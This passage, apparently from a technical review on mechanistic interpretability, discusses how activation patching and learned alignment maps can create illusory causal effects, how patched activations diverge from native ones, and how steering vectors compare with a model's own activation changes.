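gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc)

Here gap is the smallest distance from any activation to the edge of an output region, spread is the largest difference within a group along the separating direction, and max is the largest distance of any activation from zero along the steering direction. The output regions begin at ±δ_steer, and the groups lie beyond ±δ_disc. In the example, the left side is 1/1 = 1 and the right side is (3 + 1)/(2 × 4.5) ≈ 0.44. Any multiplier between these numbers is large enough to change the verb when the gender changes and small enough to keep it the same otherwise. All the conditions can hold even if the network itself does not connect gender with number.

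The proof omits a requirement for perfect alignment, which is that the network's ordinary answers must already follow the rule. It counts "no change" as correct when both prompts belong to the same group, but when both subjects are feminine, the false rule predicts "are" and the patched model still writes "is". If the network's ordinary answers don't follow the rule, the map produces the effect only when the gender changes, which is still enough to mislead.

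A patch that uses a rotation can also cause effects the receiver would not produce itself, but only under stricter conditions. Because a rotation can't amplify the difference between the groups, they must be further apart, with δ_disc greater than max + δ_steer. Each group must also have little spread along both directions.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates. They found the false gender rule in Pythia-1B and two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, patches through the best such map typically made the predicted verb form 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the figure was about 12 times for both.

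A false rule is more dangerous when it sounds plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and an interpretability benchmark had proposed that it might use a variable for carrying the one. Rotations could not align this variable with the model, but the slightly more flexible map could. Further tests suggest that the map had only joined a direction that separates sums with and without a carry to a direction that changes the answer by 10:

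- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, though carrying never does that in real addition.
- Deleting the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- Plotting the output for every position in those two dimensions showed the groups separated along one diagonal and the outputs changing along the other. For a genuine rule, that a plural subject takes a plural verb, the prompts already lay in the region for their own output.

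The deletion test is the weakest of these, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The carry variable may also exist in some non-linear form that these maps can't capture.

### What carries over to maps between models

The singular value decomposition of a matrix W between two models pairs directions in the source with directions in the receiver, so W can read gender in one model and write verb number in the other. Training W to cause a certain output requires only a source direction that separates the inputs, a receiver direction that controls the output, and activations that cluster tightly enough within each group of inputs. A non-linear map trained the same way could act as a lookup table from inputs to answers, provided that source activations identify their inputs and the receiver can produce every answer from the patched layer.

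Maps fitted by direct matching are less prone to such effects. The fitting never uses the receiver's output, so it doesn't favour maps that create a new link to produce the predicted effect. The first illusion also depends on writing into a dormant direction, which least squares and ridge regression can't do. Both solutions begin with Y X^T, where the columns of Y are the receiver's centred activations. If a direction q was constant throughout the fitting text, then q^T Y = 0, and so q^T W = 0.

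A rotation doesn't have this protection. Between models of equal width, it preserves all the source's variation and maps some of it to directions in which the receiver's activations never vary. With any method, the map can still link features that occur together in the fitting text.

Fitting a map by direct matching protects only the map against illusions. If a researcher then trains a direction d to give the best patching result through that map, this training can create the same illusions as in a single model.

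### When patched activations leave the natural distribution

Both kinds of false patch can create activations that the model would not produce by itself. To examine how common this is, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested three methods on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding a difference between two averages, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and a version of DAS. They compared the altered activations with native ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from native ones than native activations were from each other. The study doesn't estimate what share of individual patches leave the native distribution.

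Patched activations can diverge from native ones because patching combines coordinates from different activations. Suppose that native activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this. So if two variables are correlated in ordinary text, patching one of them will eventually create a combination that never occurs there.

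Patched activations that differ from those the receiver would produce itself can be harmless. If the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a patch that gives it an unusual size but the right sign doesn't change what they compute. Differences in directions that the next matrix maps to zero are also harmless, at least for claims about that matrix's output. Whether a difference matters depends on the claim, since a patch that leaves the final answer unchanged may still change what the layers in between compute.

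One of their examples shows the harmful kind. A small network has a hidden unit that computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit is now 0.5. The network classifies the input as A, as predicted, but only because of this unit, which is 0 for every real member of A.

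They also show how a patch can break a cancellation. Suppose that

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and that h₁ always equals h₂, so that only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. Take an activation (1, 1, 1, 1), where y = 1, and a donor (3, 3, −1, −1), where y = −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The patch reproduces the donor's answer exactly, through two coordinates that normally have no effect. Both vary on ordinary inputs, so checking each for dormancy would miss the problem. A learned map could cause the same failure if it translated both coordinates well but made slightly different errors in each.

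Some effects of a patch appear only in other contexts. In an extension of the first network, the patched activation still leads to class A when a signal from the context is weak. A somewhat stronger signal changes the output to a third class, though the same signal would be too weak to do this with native activations. Testing on more contexts makes such cases easier to find but can't rule them out.

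### A penalty that keeps patches closer

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each patch, they find native activations whose variables have the values that the patch is meant to produce, and average them into a target h*. The penalty is

½‖h_patched − h*‖² − ½ cos(h_patched, h*)

multiplied by an adjustable weight. In the DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange accuracy.

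In a synthetic classification task, a version of the penalty was applied by itself, only to the coordinates that carry the variables. It reduced the earth mover's distance along those coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The maps also worked better on classes left out of their training. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on such classes. But the penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active.

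For maps between models, the target is easier to find, because the receiver's own activation on the same prompt can serve as h*. The squared part of the penalty is then ordinary direct matching. Adding it to a task loss would be a compromise between fitting the map by direct matching and fitting it to the task.

### How far is too far

The earth mover's distance compares sets of activations. For a single patched activation, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

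D(h) = √((h − μ)^T Σ^(-1) (h − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of native activations. It measures distance in standard deviations, so moving 1 unit in a direction where native activations hardly vary counts for much more than moving 1 unit in a direction where they vary a lot.

A distance above 2 is unusual in one dimension, but nearly every activation exceeds 2 in thousands of dimensions. The average of D² over native activations equals the number of dimensions, since each dimension contributes 1. D is therefore usually near √768 ≈ 28 in GPT-2 small and near √4,096 = 64 in a model of width 4,096. If the activations follow a normal distribution, D varies around these values with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. A sensible cut-off can be found by measuring D on native activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ. That estimate needs many more tokens than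 dimensions, or a ridge penalty on Σ.

A distance can also be too small. The average activation has D = 0, so it passes any upper limit, even though no native activation is close to it. This matters in practice because least-squares maps pull their output towards the average. If a map's output has half of the native variance in every direction, its typical distance at width 4,096 is about 45, far below the native range around 64.

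Even with a suitable range, D can miss a patch that shifts the activation along only one direction. In 768 dimensions, an extra shift of 20 standard deviations along a nearly dormant direction raises D from about 27.7 to √(768 + 400) ≈ 34.2, which is easy to detect. A shift of 3 standard deviations along a direction that varies normally raises it only to √(768 + 9) ≈ 27.9, well within the native range. The false gender rule may involve shifts of this smaller kind, because verb number does vary in ordinary text. Measuring the shift along the patched direction separately helps detect them.

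Grant and colleagues also suggest a test of whether a divergence matters. They fit a flat surface through the patched activation's nearest native neighbours, project the patched activation onto it, and add the part the projection removed to other native activations. If the output never changes, the divergence is probably harmless, at least in the contexts tested. The test would suit translated activations well, since it needs only the receiver and some ordinary text. It might show whether the translation error alone was enough to damage Pythia-410M's answers.

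### Steering compared with the model's own activations

Steering vectors often work only at strengths well outside the natural range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the changes a model makes by itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new question. In the control prompts, they shuffled the example answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by patching the final token.

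The steering vectors were function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts with correct examples. In the table, 1 is the gain in preference for the right answer from copying in the native activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one:

| Patch at the final token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native activation at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
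| Native activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors had almost no effect at natural size, and the model's own activation at that layer also had almost none. Steering therefore didn't work by recreating the state that the correct prompt produces there.

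This result may be due more to the layer than to steering. The heads that supplied the function vectors appear to be in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, while the patches were at layers 7 and 8. At those layers, the native activation at the final token wouldn't yet contain the heads' output, so it could hardly have restored the answer. The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

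In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the correct task's vector, so outperforming a random direction would have been weak evidence that the vector carried this particular task. In Llama, only the correct one had a large effect. Studies of transferred steering vectors could use the same two controls, a vector for a different task and a version of the transferred vector scaled to the receiver's natural change.

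### Changing an answer or changing a state

Shih and colleagues distinguish three increasingly strong claims about a patch: that it changed the answer, that it changed later computation, and that it changed a state variable the model uses in its computation. The right output establishes only the first claim. The third requires that a later operation use the patched value as that kind of state.

One test used a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned to track a state through a sequence of moves and write it down after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The patch changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one token but left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from the bit, the next state should be the result of applying the next move to the altered value.

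In the two versions of the task, the next bit matched that prediction 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. Changing the upcoming move changed the result to match. A real activation was also patched in from another sequence, where a different bit had come next. The model mostly applied the current move instead of repeating that bit, so the patch had supplied a state rather than the next bit itself. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results after the same training.

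A function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases on the first version, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the direct edit used, so it didn't write to that subspace the way the direct edit did. It may have reached the same state indirectly, through later layers.

The same test could work between two models trained on the task. An experimenter would translate the source's activation for a given state, patch it into the receiver, and vary the next move. The receiver's output would change predictably with the move if the map transfers the state, but would stay the same if the map transfers only the source's next answer.
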